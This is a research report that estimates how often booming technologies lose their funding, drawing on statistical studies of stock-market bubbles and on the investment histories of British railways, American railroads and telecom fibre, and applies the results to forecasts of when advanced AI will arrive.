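# How often booming technologies lose their funding, and what that implies for AI timelines

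## What a funding collapse is and why AI timelines depend on money

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing the whole job of a human AI researcher. Most forecasters base their timelines on trends in what goes into AI, above all computing power, and those trends have continued because companies have spent more money every year. Investors just as eagerly put enormous sums into railways in the 1840s and internet companies in the late 1990s, and both lost much of their funding within a few years.

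A forecaster who assumes that spending on AI will keep growing therefore also has to estimate how likely a funding collapse is and how much it would delay capable AI. Both estimates depend on the definition of a funding collapse, which here means a fall of at least 30% from the peak in yearly investment in a technology, lasting a year or more. People often use three looser words in place of this term. A boom is a period of unusually fast growth in the price of a technology, or in investment in it, whatever follows. A crash is a large fall in share prices, and a bubble is a boom that ends in a crash. A bubble in this sense can happen without a funding collapse.

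### How money enters a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when an AI capability might arrive. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would sooner rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The condition on the 2027 forecast does not cover a fall in investment, because nobody would have chosen that slowdown, so its probability has to be estimated separately.

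Money affects AI timelines because it buys computing power, or compute. A company spends it on AI chips and on the buildings and power to run them, then divides the resulting compute between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. More compute generally yields a more capable model, as does algorithmic progress, which means any improvement that gets a more capable model out of the same compute. Forecasters often combine the two into one quantity, "effective compute". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model that sets the amount of effective compute a milestone requires and then calculates when growth will reach that amount, so slower growth means a later date.

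Algorithmic progress also depends on money, because researchers need salaries and compute for their experiments. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, argued on these grounds that a burst bubble might slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Investment and the number of people joining the field have both grown exponentially, and a burst would end the first trend and probably the second. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the size of the effect is harder to estimate.

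### Who pays, and how much

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure, or capex (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips), in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. By comparison, those four and Oracle together spent $95 billion in fiscal 2020, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). Some of the money has little to do with AI. For example, only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud division.

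For years the large technology firms paid for nearly all of this out of their own profits, but they can no longer quite do so. Free cash flow, the cash a business has left after paying for capex, fell to $62 billion at Fitzgerald's four companies in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year before. At Alphabet, Google's parent, third-quarter capex equalled 121% of the cash the business brought in, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

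The firms have filled the gap with outside money. FactSet calculates that new borrowing by the five firms equalled 9% of their capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026. Shareholders have put in new money too, most visibly when Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share sale in June 2026. Other companies, usually with money from private lenders, also build data centers and lease them to the technology firms, which have signed about $820 billion of commitments that do not yet appear as debts on their balance sheets.

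Venture capital, the money that investors put into young private companies, funds the AI developers that have no other large business behind them. In an essay published with Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, the financial historian Edward Chancellor writes that AI startups raised over $200 billion in 2025, including $40 billion by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and $16.5 billion by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which let it raise money without borrowing more. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company has signed deals committing it to $900 billion of future spending on compute and infrastructure, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months.

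Adding these sums would count some dollars twice. A startup raises money from investors and pays much of it to a cloud company for compute, and the cloud company spends it on chips. That money then appears in both the venture total and the capex total.

### Base rates, reference classes and hazards

People usually estimate the probability of a rare event by counting how often it has happened before. Suppose a historian lists 20 technology booms and finds that 8 ended in a funding collapse. The list is the reference class, the past cases that the historian treats as comparable with AI. The base rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

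That figure doesn't show when a collapse is likely to happen, which matters for a timeline. Suppose also that the 20 booms lasted a total of 80 years, counting each until it collapsed or petered out. Eight collapses in 80 boom-years give a hazard of 10%, which is the probability that a boom still going today collapses within the coming year. The chance of a collapse in the next three years is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The 27% is the relevant figure for someone who expects very capable AI within three years, because a later collapse would come too late to delay it.

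Calculating the base rate is easy, but people disagree about which booms to count. If the historian counts only booms that involved heavy construction, and 5 of those 8 collapsed, the base rate rises to 63%, but on much thinner evidence. The investor Jeremy Grantham describes a real list whose base rate also depends on which cases are included. His firm, GMO, studied over 300 cases in which the price of an asset rose two standard deviations above its long-term trend. (He calls every such case a bubble, whatever happened next.) In large developed stock markets, prices had always fallen back to the trend until the American market failed to do so after its peak in December 2021. In natural resources and in developing countries, some of the rises turned out to be permanent. The base rate for AI therefore depends on which of these cases one thinks it belongs with. Because GMO's list records only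 prices, it can provide a base rate for price crashes but not for falls in investment.

### Four events and how to tell whether they have happened

EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of bubble. In financial markets, hopes of rising prices push an asset's price above its underlying value until investors lose confidence. In the real economy, companies build more than anyone needs yet, as American railroads did in the nineteenth century, and then stop building. The two typically go together, as EconoFact notes, which is why people confuse them. For AI, it helps to divide them further into four events that could happen in any combination.

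| Event | Threshold | Data source | When one could judge a fall in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price crash | The "Magnificent 7" technology shares together close at least 40% below their highest close of the previous two years | Daily share prices | 31 December 2027 |
| Fall in venture funding | Private AI companies raise at least 30% less in a calendar year than in the peak year | Yearly totals from deal databases such as PitchBook and Crunchbase | End of January 2028 |
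| Fall in capital expenditure | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spend at least 30% less over four quarters than in the peak four quarters | Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compiled as Epoch AI does | End of February 2028 |
| Fall in the leading labs' compute | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have less compute than twelve months earlier | Outside estimates, checked against company filings | Mid-2028 |

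Someone else could defend different thresholds. A 40% fall in share prices is deep enough to exclude an ordinary bad year. The Magnificent 7 (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) include the main buyers of AI chips and the main seller, though Apple and Tesla fit the purpose less well.

Venture funding is a flawed measure because it leaves out money that companies raise once they go public, and this will matter soon. OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about a quarter of what AI startups raised in 2025. Anthropic has now gone public and OpenAI plans to wait until at least 2027, so the venture total could drop by nearly the threshold amount even in a year when both companies raise more than ever.

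Capital expenditure is the cleanest of the four measures. The five firms must report it every quarter, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, names the accounting tags for the figures in the filings. Its series counts cash payments for property and equipment but not new finance leases, so its totals are lower than those of analysts who include the leases. A forecaster should use one measure consistently.

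Compute is the hardest to observe and the slowest to fall. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this pace had always held, no chip ever wore out, and this year's chips came to 100 units of computing power, all the chips ever sold would come to about 167 units. If the trend continued, next year's sales would add 250 more. If sales instead fell by 30%, to 70 units, the total would still rise, to about 237. The total's annual growth would drop from 150% to 42%, a large change for a timeline. The labs' own compute would shrink only if they lost the use of chips they already had, for instance because one of them could no longer pay to rent them.

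### Two cases where the events came apart

In 2022 the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 25%, growth stocks by 35% and the Magnificent 7 by almost 50%, according to Grantham. The fall in the Magnificent 7 counts as a crash under the 40% threshold, but investment still rose. Alphabet's capex grew from $24.6 billion in 2021 to $31.5 billion in 2022, and Meta's from about $19 billion to about $32 billion, according to their annual reports. Anthropic, then a year old, raised $580 million, up from $124 million the year before. Amazon and Meta each cut capex by less than a fifth in 2023, so the fall in share prices may have had some delayed effect, but nothing close to a 30% drop in investment. Share prices would have been a poor reason to lengthen an AI timeline in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT was released.

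Grantham thinks that ChatGPT cut the 2022 decline short. If he is right, we can conclude that share prices can fall by half without reducing investment if they recover soon, but we don't know what three bad years would have done. The firms could also ignore their share prices in 2022 because they were spending their own cash. By 2026 they were selling shares and bonds to pay for data centers, which made them more dependent on investors. A crash is therefore probably more likely to reduce capex now than it was then.

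So far, AI spending has followed share prices only loosely. On 28 October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading, which wiped out over $280 billion of market value. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company nonetheless confirmed its spending plans, and puts expected capex at $200 billion for 2026 and $300 billion for 2027. However, one evening of trading is a weak test of the link between share prices and spending.

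Anthropic's flotation the following month is a second, stranger case. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). On 24 November, during a wider selloff of technology shares, the price fell as low as $75.61, 32% below the opening trade, and closed at $81.91, below the offer price, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. By early December the shares were nearly 46% above the offer price, according to figures from the Chinese finance portal CFi.CN, in *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026).

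The fall in Anthropic's share price did not change what the company could spend, because a company receives its money when it sells the shares. *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the flotation raised $93.5 billion, including the extra shares the underwriters opted to buy. That is more than the $70 billion of compute bills due within the year. Later price changes affect the terms of the company's next share sale and the mood of investors in similar companies. That mood did not spread evenly, though. While Anthropic's shares were recovering, OpenAI was reportedly struggling to close a $20 billion private round (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). A forecaster who treated a fall below the offer price as the start of a collapse would have announced one on 24 November and withdrawn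 it within two weeks.

### The working definition and its gaps

The event to forecast for AI timelines is therefore a fall in investment. Share prices too often move for reasons that don't affect data centers, and the labs' total compute would fall so late, if at all, that most of the damage to progress would already have happened. The measure of investment is the five firms' capex, because most of the money ends up there, whoever first supplied it. A 30% fall is far larger than a normal adjustment. In October, for example, Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by about 3%, from $175 billion to $170 billion.

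Because the test uses yearly totals, it takes into account how long a drop in spending lasts. If spending were otherwise flat, a two-quarter pause would count only if it cut spending in those quarters by at least 60%.

FactSet expects the five firms' cash capex to exceed $690 billion in fiscal 2026, over 80% more than the year before, which puts fiscal 2025 at around $380 billion. A 30% fall from the 2026 figure would leave about $480 billion, so the AI industry could suffer a funding collapse and still spend more than it did in 2025. If spending first climbs to a trillion dollars in 2027, a 30% fall would bring it back to roughly the 2026 level. "Collapse" is a strong word for such a fall, but companies that had borrowed on the assumption of further growth might well see it that way.

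The definition applies whatever the cause. In November 2026 voters in Texas and Georgia elected governors who had promised to stop new data center construction, and Microsoft's cut in October happened because other companies delivered capacity late. If such obstacles reduced capex by 30%, that would count as a funding collapse even if investors were as keen as ever. An agreed pause in AI development could also reduce capex that much, so a forecaster whose timeline already allows for a deliberate slowdown should take care not to count it twice.

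Accounting and prices can also distort the measure. A firm that leases a data center instead of building it reports lower capex for the same compute. FactSet attributes part of the rise in spending in 2026 to more expensive memory chips, so a fall in chip prices could reduce spending without reducing the number of chips. And a total for five firms would not show the failure of a single lab, which might matter a lot if that lab were leading.

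The largest gap, though, is slower growth, since investment can level off or rise less quickly without ever falling by 30%. New computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, with no collapse in between. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect further slowing. Investors who are unsure of their returns will spend in steps and wait for results before spending more, and each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the product. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI has by then become a transformative commercial success.

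Slower growth in compute can delay AI milestones by years, even without a funding collapse. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) illustrates this with a scenario based on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. In that scenario, the slowdown moves the forecast date for AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033.

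## What statistical studies say about how often booms end in crashes

Economists have studied price crashes far more often than falls in investment, partly because monthly records of share prices go back more than two centuries. Their estimates of how often a boom ends badly range from about 10% to 73%. Most of that gap comes from differences in what the studies counted, so a forecaster needs to know what each figure measures before using it as a base rate.

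### Industries that doubled in two years

Of the statistical studies, *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) counts the events most like a technology boom. It tests the view of Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics, that nobody has found a systematic way to identify a bubble before it ends. The study sorts American shares from 1926 to 2014 into 48 industries and counts a run-up when an industry's shares had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to have returned at least 50% over five years, a condition meant to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. The study dates each run-up from the first month that met the test and ignores any repeat in the same industry for the next two years.

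"Bubbles for Fama" identifies 40 run-ups in US industry share prices between 1928 and 2012. In 21 of them (53%), shares crashed within two years of the run-up first becoming visible, where a crash is a fall of at least 40% from any point in that period. The chance of a crash in an ordinary two-year period was 14%, or 11% after 1970. Outside the United States, 53 of 107 run-ups (50%) were followed by crashes, compared with 24% of ordinary periods. These 107 cases are a weaker check than their number suggests because many countries shared the internet boom of the late 1990s and the commodity boom of 2007.

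The crash rate depends heavily on how far prices have already risen.

| Rise over two years, both in itself and relative to the market | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Share that boomed again | Run-ups abroad | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 77 | 36% | 14% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% or more | 40 | 53% | 18% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% or more | 21 | 76% | 10% | 74 | 53% |
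| 150% or more | 15 | 80% | 13% | 51 | 67% |

"Boomed again" means the shares beat Treasury bills by at least 40% over the following two years. The rows overlap, because an industry that has risen 150% has also risen 100%, so the 80% figure (12 crashes out of 15 booms) mostly describes the same booms at a later stage.

An investor who bought all 40 industries when they first qualified would still have matched the market over the next two years. The 21 that crashed lost 42% on average and the other 19 gained 46%, so the losses and gains almost exactly cancelled out. This is why Greenwood and colleagues think Fama is right about average returns and wrong about crashes. But matching the market was a poor result, because the market returned nothing over the two years, about 10% less than Treasury bills.

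The crashes were also hard to time. On average, prices rose another 30% and peaked six months after the run-up first became visible. Nine of the 21 crashes began within three months, but computer hardware stocks, which qualified as a run-up in March 1999, rose another 113% over 17 months before falling. If the risk were constant, a 53% chance of a crash over two years would mean about a 31% chance each year for industries that hadn't already crashed. The study doesn't show whether the risk stays that high after the second year.

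Health care shows how wrong a seller could be. American health care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained another 70% by April 1980. At that point they met the test a second time, and they rose a further 124% in the next two years. Someone who sold in April 1978 missed a nearly fourfold rise, and in neither two-year window did the shares fall more than 28% from a high. (The paper's introduction gives a gain of over 65% a year for the three years after April 1978, but the returns in its table work out at about 25%.)

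### Whole stock markets

National markets have crashed much less often after a boom. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, collected yearly returns for about 40 countries from 1900 to 2014, mostly in US dollars, including markets wiped out by wars and revolutions. He found 72 cases in which a market doubled within a calendar year and 460 in which it doubled over three years. He defined a crash as a loss of at least half, because a 50% loss erases the gain from a doubling.

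A boom raised the odds of a crash, but they stayed fairly low. Five years after a three-year doubling, 10% of the markets were at less than half the level they had reached, compared with 6% over all five-year periods. Another 22% had doubled again. After a one-year doubling, the figures were 15% and 26%.

*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) uses the longest run of data available for one country, a monthly price index of 100 large American companies. In 65 of the months covered, the index was at least twice as high as three years earlier. Within the next five years, it lost the whole gain after 10 of those months (15%) and doubled again after 7. In 394 months, the index was at least 50% higher than three years earlier. It lost the whole gain after 50 of those months (13%) and rose another 50% after 144. A 50% gain is easier to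 erase than a doubling, because it takes a fall of one third rather than one half.

Goetzmann and colleagues conclude that booms of every size more often lead to another boom than to a full reversal. Their own counts don't support this for doublings, which led to 10 full reversals and 7 further booms. They warn against reading much into such small numbers, which may come from only one or two historical episodes.

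Two counts from the International Monetary Fund are a little higher. The economist Michael Bordo, interviewed in IMF Survey's *Is "benign neglect" the right response to asset price booms?*, found that in 15 rich countries since 1970, busts followed 4 of 24 share price booms (17%) and 11 of 20 property booms (55%). Another IMF study, summarised in Builder's *Bubble Redux*, put the rates at 25% for shares and 40% for housing. In that study, a share price bust meant a fall of more than 37% and a housing bust a fall of only 14%, so the rates don't show that houses are the riskier investment.

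### Major innovations

The highest figure comes from a study that selected its cases by invention instead of by share price movements. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, testing whether the shares of the companies behind each one had risen rapidly and then declined. It found such a bubble in 73% of cases. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when other products could build on it, and when the public had heard more about it.

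The shares of these companies also beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end, so on average the decline did not erase the whole rise. Many of these bubbles would not count as full reversals in Goetzmann's sense, which largely explains how 73% and 10% can both be right.

The 73% is the share of the 51 innovations that had both a boom and a decline, not the chance that a technology boom will end in a crash. If some of the 51 never had a boom, the share of booms that ended in a decline must be higher than 73%. But a decline counted here could be much milder than the 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues required.

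### Why the answers differ so much

How often booms end in crashes depends heavily on how large a fall counts as a crash and when it is measured. Precious metal shares qualified as a run-up in December 1979, rose another 108%, then fell 48% from their peak, but after two years they were still 9% higher than when they qualified. Greenwood and colleagues count this as a crash. Goetzmann uses only the level at the end of the period, so his method would have recorded a small gain.

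Both papers give enough detail about individual cases for anyone to count them again using a single rule. The table below does this for Greenwood's 40 industries and for the 72 national markets that doubled in a calendar year.

| What happened in the next two years | National markets | US industries |
|---|---|---|
| Down by at least half at the end of the two years | 6 of 72 (8%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
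| Down by at least 40% from a high at some point | 15 of 72 (21%) | 21 of 40 (53%) |

Switching from the stricter test to the looser one multiplies the crash rate by about two and a half in both columns. Switching from national markets to industries has about the same effect. Together, the two changes raise the rate from 8% to 53%, without any dispute about what happened to prices.

A longer window raises the rate again. Five years after their doubling, 11 of the 72 markets (15%) stood at less than half their boom level. But 18 (25%) had ended at least one of those five years below half, and 30 (42%) had fallen at least 40% from an earlier year-end high. Grantham's list has no deadline, which helps explain why nearly every boom on it in a large developed market ended with a return to trend.

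The difference between markets and industries is harder to explain. Part of it arises because Goetzmann had only year-end values for markets and so missed falls that reversed within a year. His sample of 72 booms also includes seven from 1933 and five from 1985, when a steep fall in the dollar inflated foreign returns measured in dollars. Others were recoveries from disaster, such as Germany in 1949, Britain in 1975 and Russia in 1999. A market that doubles while recovering is probably less likely to crash than one at a record high, and Greenwood and colleagues tried to exclude such recoveries. The 10% figure is therefore a poor guide to booms in new technology.

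### How many separate cases there really are

The studies also contain fewer independent cases than their totals suggest, because the periods they count overlap. A market that doubled over the three years to June very likely also doubled over the three years to July. Goetzmann and colleagues therefore count a single boom many times, and a boom that stays above the threshold for two years carries far more weight than one that passes it for a month. Goetzmann's 460 three-year doublings also overlap, from one year to the next.

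Greenwood and colleagues avoid this by counting each industry at most once every two years, but several industries can still share one boom. Computer hardware, software, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as four crashes, although all belonged to the internet boom. If a new wave begins whenever more than 18 months pass without a new run-up, the 40 run-ups form 15 waves. In six waves every run-up crashed, in seven none did, and in the other two only some did.

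Depending on how one treats the mixed waves, between 40% and 53% of waves crashed. Grouping the cases therefore leaves the estimate close to where it was, but with much more uncertainty around it. If the 40 run-ups were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 67%. For 8 crashes in 15 waves it runs from about 30% to 75%. Richardson (2018), in *Discussion of “Bubbles for Fama”*, reached a similar view by looking at how closely industries move together. He thinks the data contain about 20 independent run-ups, of which 10 crashed, and doubts that anyone can learn from so few what distinguishes the run-ups that crash. (Greenwood and colleagues believe that several features do, including rising volatility and heavy sales of new shares.)

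### Choosing cases with hindsight

Greenwood and colleagues chose their cases by a rule that an investor could have applied at the time. The list of 51 major innovations required hindsight, because it takes decades to learn which innovations are major. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of that project, used a more selective list of 16 "epochal" innovations.

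The selection of innovations could bias the 73% in either direction. Bubbles were larger for innovations that the public knew about, and historians are more likely to list famous innovations, which would make the figure too high. But a technology that boomed, crashed and then came to nothing would never qualify as a major innovation, and leaving out such cases would make the figure too low.

Pastor and Veronesi (2005), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show how hindsight can create the appearance of a bubble even if investors make no mistakes. In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology is. While few companies use it, its failure would hurt only those companies, and investors can protect themselves by spreading their money. As it becomes likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, investors can no longer avoid its risks this way. They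 demand a higher return for bearing them, which pushes share prices down. Anyone who looks back at technologies that did spread will therefore see prices rise and then fall, although investors could not have predicted the fall. Pastor and Veronesi report that the model fits American railways before the Civil War and internet companies in the 1990s.

If this is right, a high rate of past bubbles among successful technologies is less useful for forecasting than it seems, because nobody knows during a boom whether the technology will succeed.

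Statistical tests for bubbles look for explosive price growth. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the most widely used test raises too many false alarms when a new technology is improving companies' real prospects. After correcting for this, the paper finds explosive growth in the internet boom only from December 1999 to March 2000. Major innovations improve companies' prospects, so any count of bubbles among them needs a test that can distinguish a bubble from price growth that reflects those prospects.

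### Do booms predict crashes, or only bigger swings?

Everyone in this debate accepts that crashes are more common after a boom, but they disagree about whether further large gains are more common too. If they are, a boom predicts only wider price swings, and a forecaster should raise the probability of a second boom as well as that of a crash.

Goetzmann and colleagues repeated Greenwood and colleagues' industry study on data up to 2024, which included 48 booms, and on a separate set of 68 industries between 1871 and 1938, which included 52. Both times the average return after a boom was flat, as in the original study. They then took industries that had doubled within 12 months and compared their returns over the next year with those of all industries at all times. Measured against the market, returns after a boom were more spread out in both directions, but their average was close to that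 of all industries.

Richardson objects that a 40% fall would be unremarkable given ordinary volatility. If a price moves at random with no upward drift, its expected largest fall over T years is σ√(πT/2), where σ is its yearly volatility. For the median industry σ is 26%, so the formula gives 0.46 over two years, or a fall of about 37% if read as a change in the logarithm of the price. Richardson puts it at around 40%, or about 33% after allowing for the usual upward drift in share prices. He also points out that industries whose shares have recently plunged are more likely to crash too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that earlier euphoria causes crashes.

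The formula exaggerates the danger in normal times. With no drift, it implies that a typical industry would fall 40% in about a third of all two-year periods, whereas Greenwood and colleagues found that this happened in 14%. But the formula does show how sensitive crashes are to volatility, since raising σ from 26% to 33% lifts the implied crash rate from about a third to over half.

Greenwood and colleagues give two replies to the objection that booms only make prices more volatile. First, among industries that had been equally volatile over the previous year, those with a run-up still crashed far more often. Second, in their American data, the chance of another boom fell from 20% after a rise of 50% to 13% after a rise of 150%, while the chance of a crash rose from 20% to 80%. The first reply is weaker because past volatility is an imperfect guide to future volatility, so an industry with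 stable prices could still be entering a volatile period. The second avoids this problem, because if booms only increased volatility, large gains should have become more common along with crashes.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to subtract the market's return. When Goetzmann and colleagues don't subtract it, they find clearly worse returns after a boom in data from 1926 to 2024, much as Greenwood and colleagues would expect. The difference disappears when they do subtract it, because booming industries tend to crash when the whole market is falling. In the 21 crashes that Greenwood and colleagues found, the market lost an average of 13% over two years.

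Someone choosing between industries should subtract the market's return from each industry's return, because the alternative is to own other shares. Someone worried about funding should use the unadjusted return, because a company that needs to sell shares after a 50% fall raises less money whether or not other companies' shares have fallen too. Measured by unadjusted returns, the evidence favours Greenwood and colleagues, although it depends heavily on a few market-wide slumps, such as those that began in 1929, 1973 and 2000.

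### Which figure answers which question

A forecaster might want to narrow the 40 industry run-ups to those that involved new technology, since the full list includes tobacco, textiles and restaurants. The crash rate then depends on which industries count as new technology. Cars, aircraft, drugs, computers, software, and electrical, electronic and measuring equipment account for 14 of the run-ups, and 6 of those crashed (43%). Chemicals and electric utilities were also fairly new technologies in 1929, and including them brings the count to 8 of 16 (50%). The narrower class fits the question better, but under either definition all of its crashes came in two waves, 1928–29 and 1999–2000, so it contains only two separate disasters.

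| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A US industry has doubled in two years and far outpaced the market. How often does it fall 40% from a high within two more years? | 53% (21 of 40), against 14% in ordinary periods | Greenwood and colleagues |
| How often does that happen after a rise of 150%? | 80% (12 of 15) | Greenwood and colleagues |
| How often does it happen outside the United States after a doubling? | 50% (53 of 107), against 24% in ordinary periods | Greenwood and colleagues |
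| A national market has doubled in three years. How often is it below half that level five years later? | 10% (47 of 451 with enough data), against 6% in ordinary periods | Goetzmann |
| The whole US market has doubled in three years. How often does it give back the entire gain within five years? | 15% (10 of 65 overlapping months) | Goetzmann and colleagues |
| How often does a share price boom in a rich country end in a bust? | 17% (4 of 24 since 1970) | IMF Survey |
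| How often has a major innovation led to a rise and fall in its makers' shares? | 73% of 51 | Sorescu and colleagues |

All of these figures measure prices, not investment. Sorescu and colleagues found that innovating companies usually sold new shares during a bubble, and sold more when the bubble was larger. This is the closest evidence on investment in these studies, and it gives a reason to expect less money after a crash, but it does not show how much less.

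## Railways, telecoms and other infrastructure booms

Railways and telecom networks have yearly investment records, which show lost funding more directly than share prices do. After the best-known booms, yearly investment fell by between half and four fifths, far more than the 30% fall that this report counts as a funding collapse. Use of the technology still kept growing, and in two of the three most famous cases companies continued building long after share prices had peaked.

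### British railways in the 1830s and 1840s

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) ranks the British railway mania of the 1840s above every other technology mania by many measures. Investment in railways rose from £5.0 million in 1844 to £43.9 million in 1847, which was 7.3% of national output and half of all investment in the country that year. Railway investment was 44% below this peak by 1849 and 78% below it by 1852, when it was £9.7 million, or 1.7% of output. It then stayed between £9 million and £13 million a year for the rest of the decade.

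Private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, supplied nearly all of the money for British railways during the Railway Mania, while governments in other countries helped to pay for theirs. Investors bought their shares in instalments. The buyer of a typical £20 share put down £1 and owed the rest, which the company called in as work went on (Odlyzko 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*).

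Britain's railways cost more to build and run than investors had expected, and demand was lower. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848. Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, which had once reached £120, were worth £20 by the end of 1849. Traffic kept growing, but there were too many lines. Total railway revenue rose from £8.4 million in 1847 to £15.0 million in 1852, while the length of line in service grew from 3,945 miles to 7,336.

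An earlier railway boom is harder to classify. Investment peaked at £11.0 million in 1839, about 2% of output, and fell 56% by 1843, which easily meets the definition of a funding collapse. Yet the boom paid off, as Odlyzko (2010) points out in *This time is different*. By 1843–44, people who had invested in the mid-1830s were earning more than they would have from government bonds. Britain was in a depression for most of the years when investment was falling, which must have discouraged new projects. Spending also fell because companies were finishing the lines they had begun, as it would have whether or not the lines were a good idea. The length of line in service doubled between 1839 and 1843.

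Investment in a technology can collapse even when its investors were right. Odlyzko thinks the railway profits of the 1830s misled investors in the 1840s, who expected similar profits from a much larger network.

### American railroads before and after 1873

American railroad companies borrowed heavily, largely by selling bonds. At the height of the boom, about a tenth of American workers outside farming were helping to expand the network, and construction took about half of the metal industry's output, according to a teaching unit from Virginia Tech. Economic historians' later estimates, based on track mileage and construction costs, show the railroads' capital spending falling 75%, from $429 million in 1871 (perhaps 5% of national output) to $106 million in 1876. It did not pass its old peak until 1881. The country nevertheless had a third more track in 1876 than in 1871.

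Railroad building in the United States began to fall before the financial panic of September 1873. FRED's quarterly series, *Miles of Railroad Track Laid on Main Lines for United States*, shows that builders laid 46% less track in the first half of 1873 than in the same months of 1872. The annual total fell from 7,160 miles in 1872 to 1,333 in 1875.

EconoFact's account fits this order of events. The railroads had more bonds for sale than investors wanted to buy, many companies went bankrupt, and their failure brought down one of the biggest banks in New York. On this account, the panic began as a result of the collapse in railroad funding, although the panic surely made that collapse deeper and longer.

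American railroad investment later collapsed three more times, falling 66% between 1881 and 1885, 89% between 1893 and 1896, and 61% between 1910 and 1915. The network still grew from about 53,000 miles of track in 1869 to 368,000 in 1911. A list of technology booms that includes American railroads only once would therefore count one collapse instead of four. This makes the base rate per technology quite different from the base rate per boom, and a forecaster who wants the chance of a collapse in the next few years needs the rate per boom.

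### Dot-coms and fibre networks

The term "dot-com crash" covers two industries with very different needs for money. Internet companies such as Pets.com and Webvan had huge stock market values but built little. Odlyzko says in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that they put up some warehouses, but nothing on the scale of today's data centers. Telecom companies did the heavy spending, laying fibre-optic cable to carry the expected traffic.

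American telecom companies increased their annual investment from $55.3 billion in 1996 to $118.1 billion in 2000, about 1.2% of national output, according to *Broadband Investment Continues Trending Down in 2016* (Brogan, 2017), a brief from the industry association USTelecom. By 2003 investment had fallen 52% to $57.0 billion, almost its 1996 level. These totals include ordinary telephone, mobile and cable companies, so spending on long-distance fibre alone probably fell further. Investment has not returned to its 2000 level. It came closest in 2022, at $102.4 billion, according to USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024), and the gap is much wider after adjusting for inflation.

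Part of the explanation is a new telecommunications law in 1996, which encouraged many companies to enter the market. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that nobody can understand the boom and bust without considering the changes in regulation and technology, which made forecasts of the industry's future very uncertain and, as it turned out, badly wrong.

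The worst of these forecasts concerned internet traffic. Most people in the industry believed it was doubling every three or four months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes former Federal Communications Commission chairman Reed Hundt, who wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001) found that traffic had grown that fast in 1995 and 1996, but had only about doubled each year before and after.

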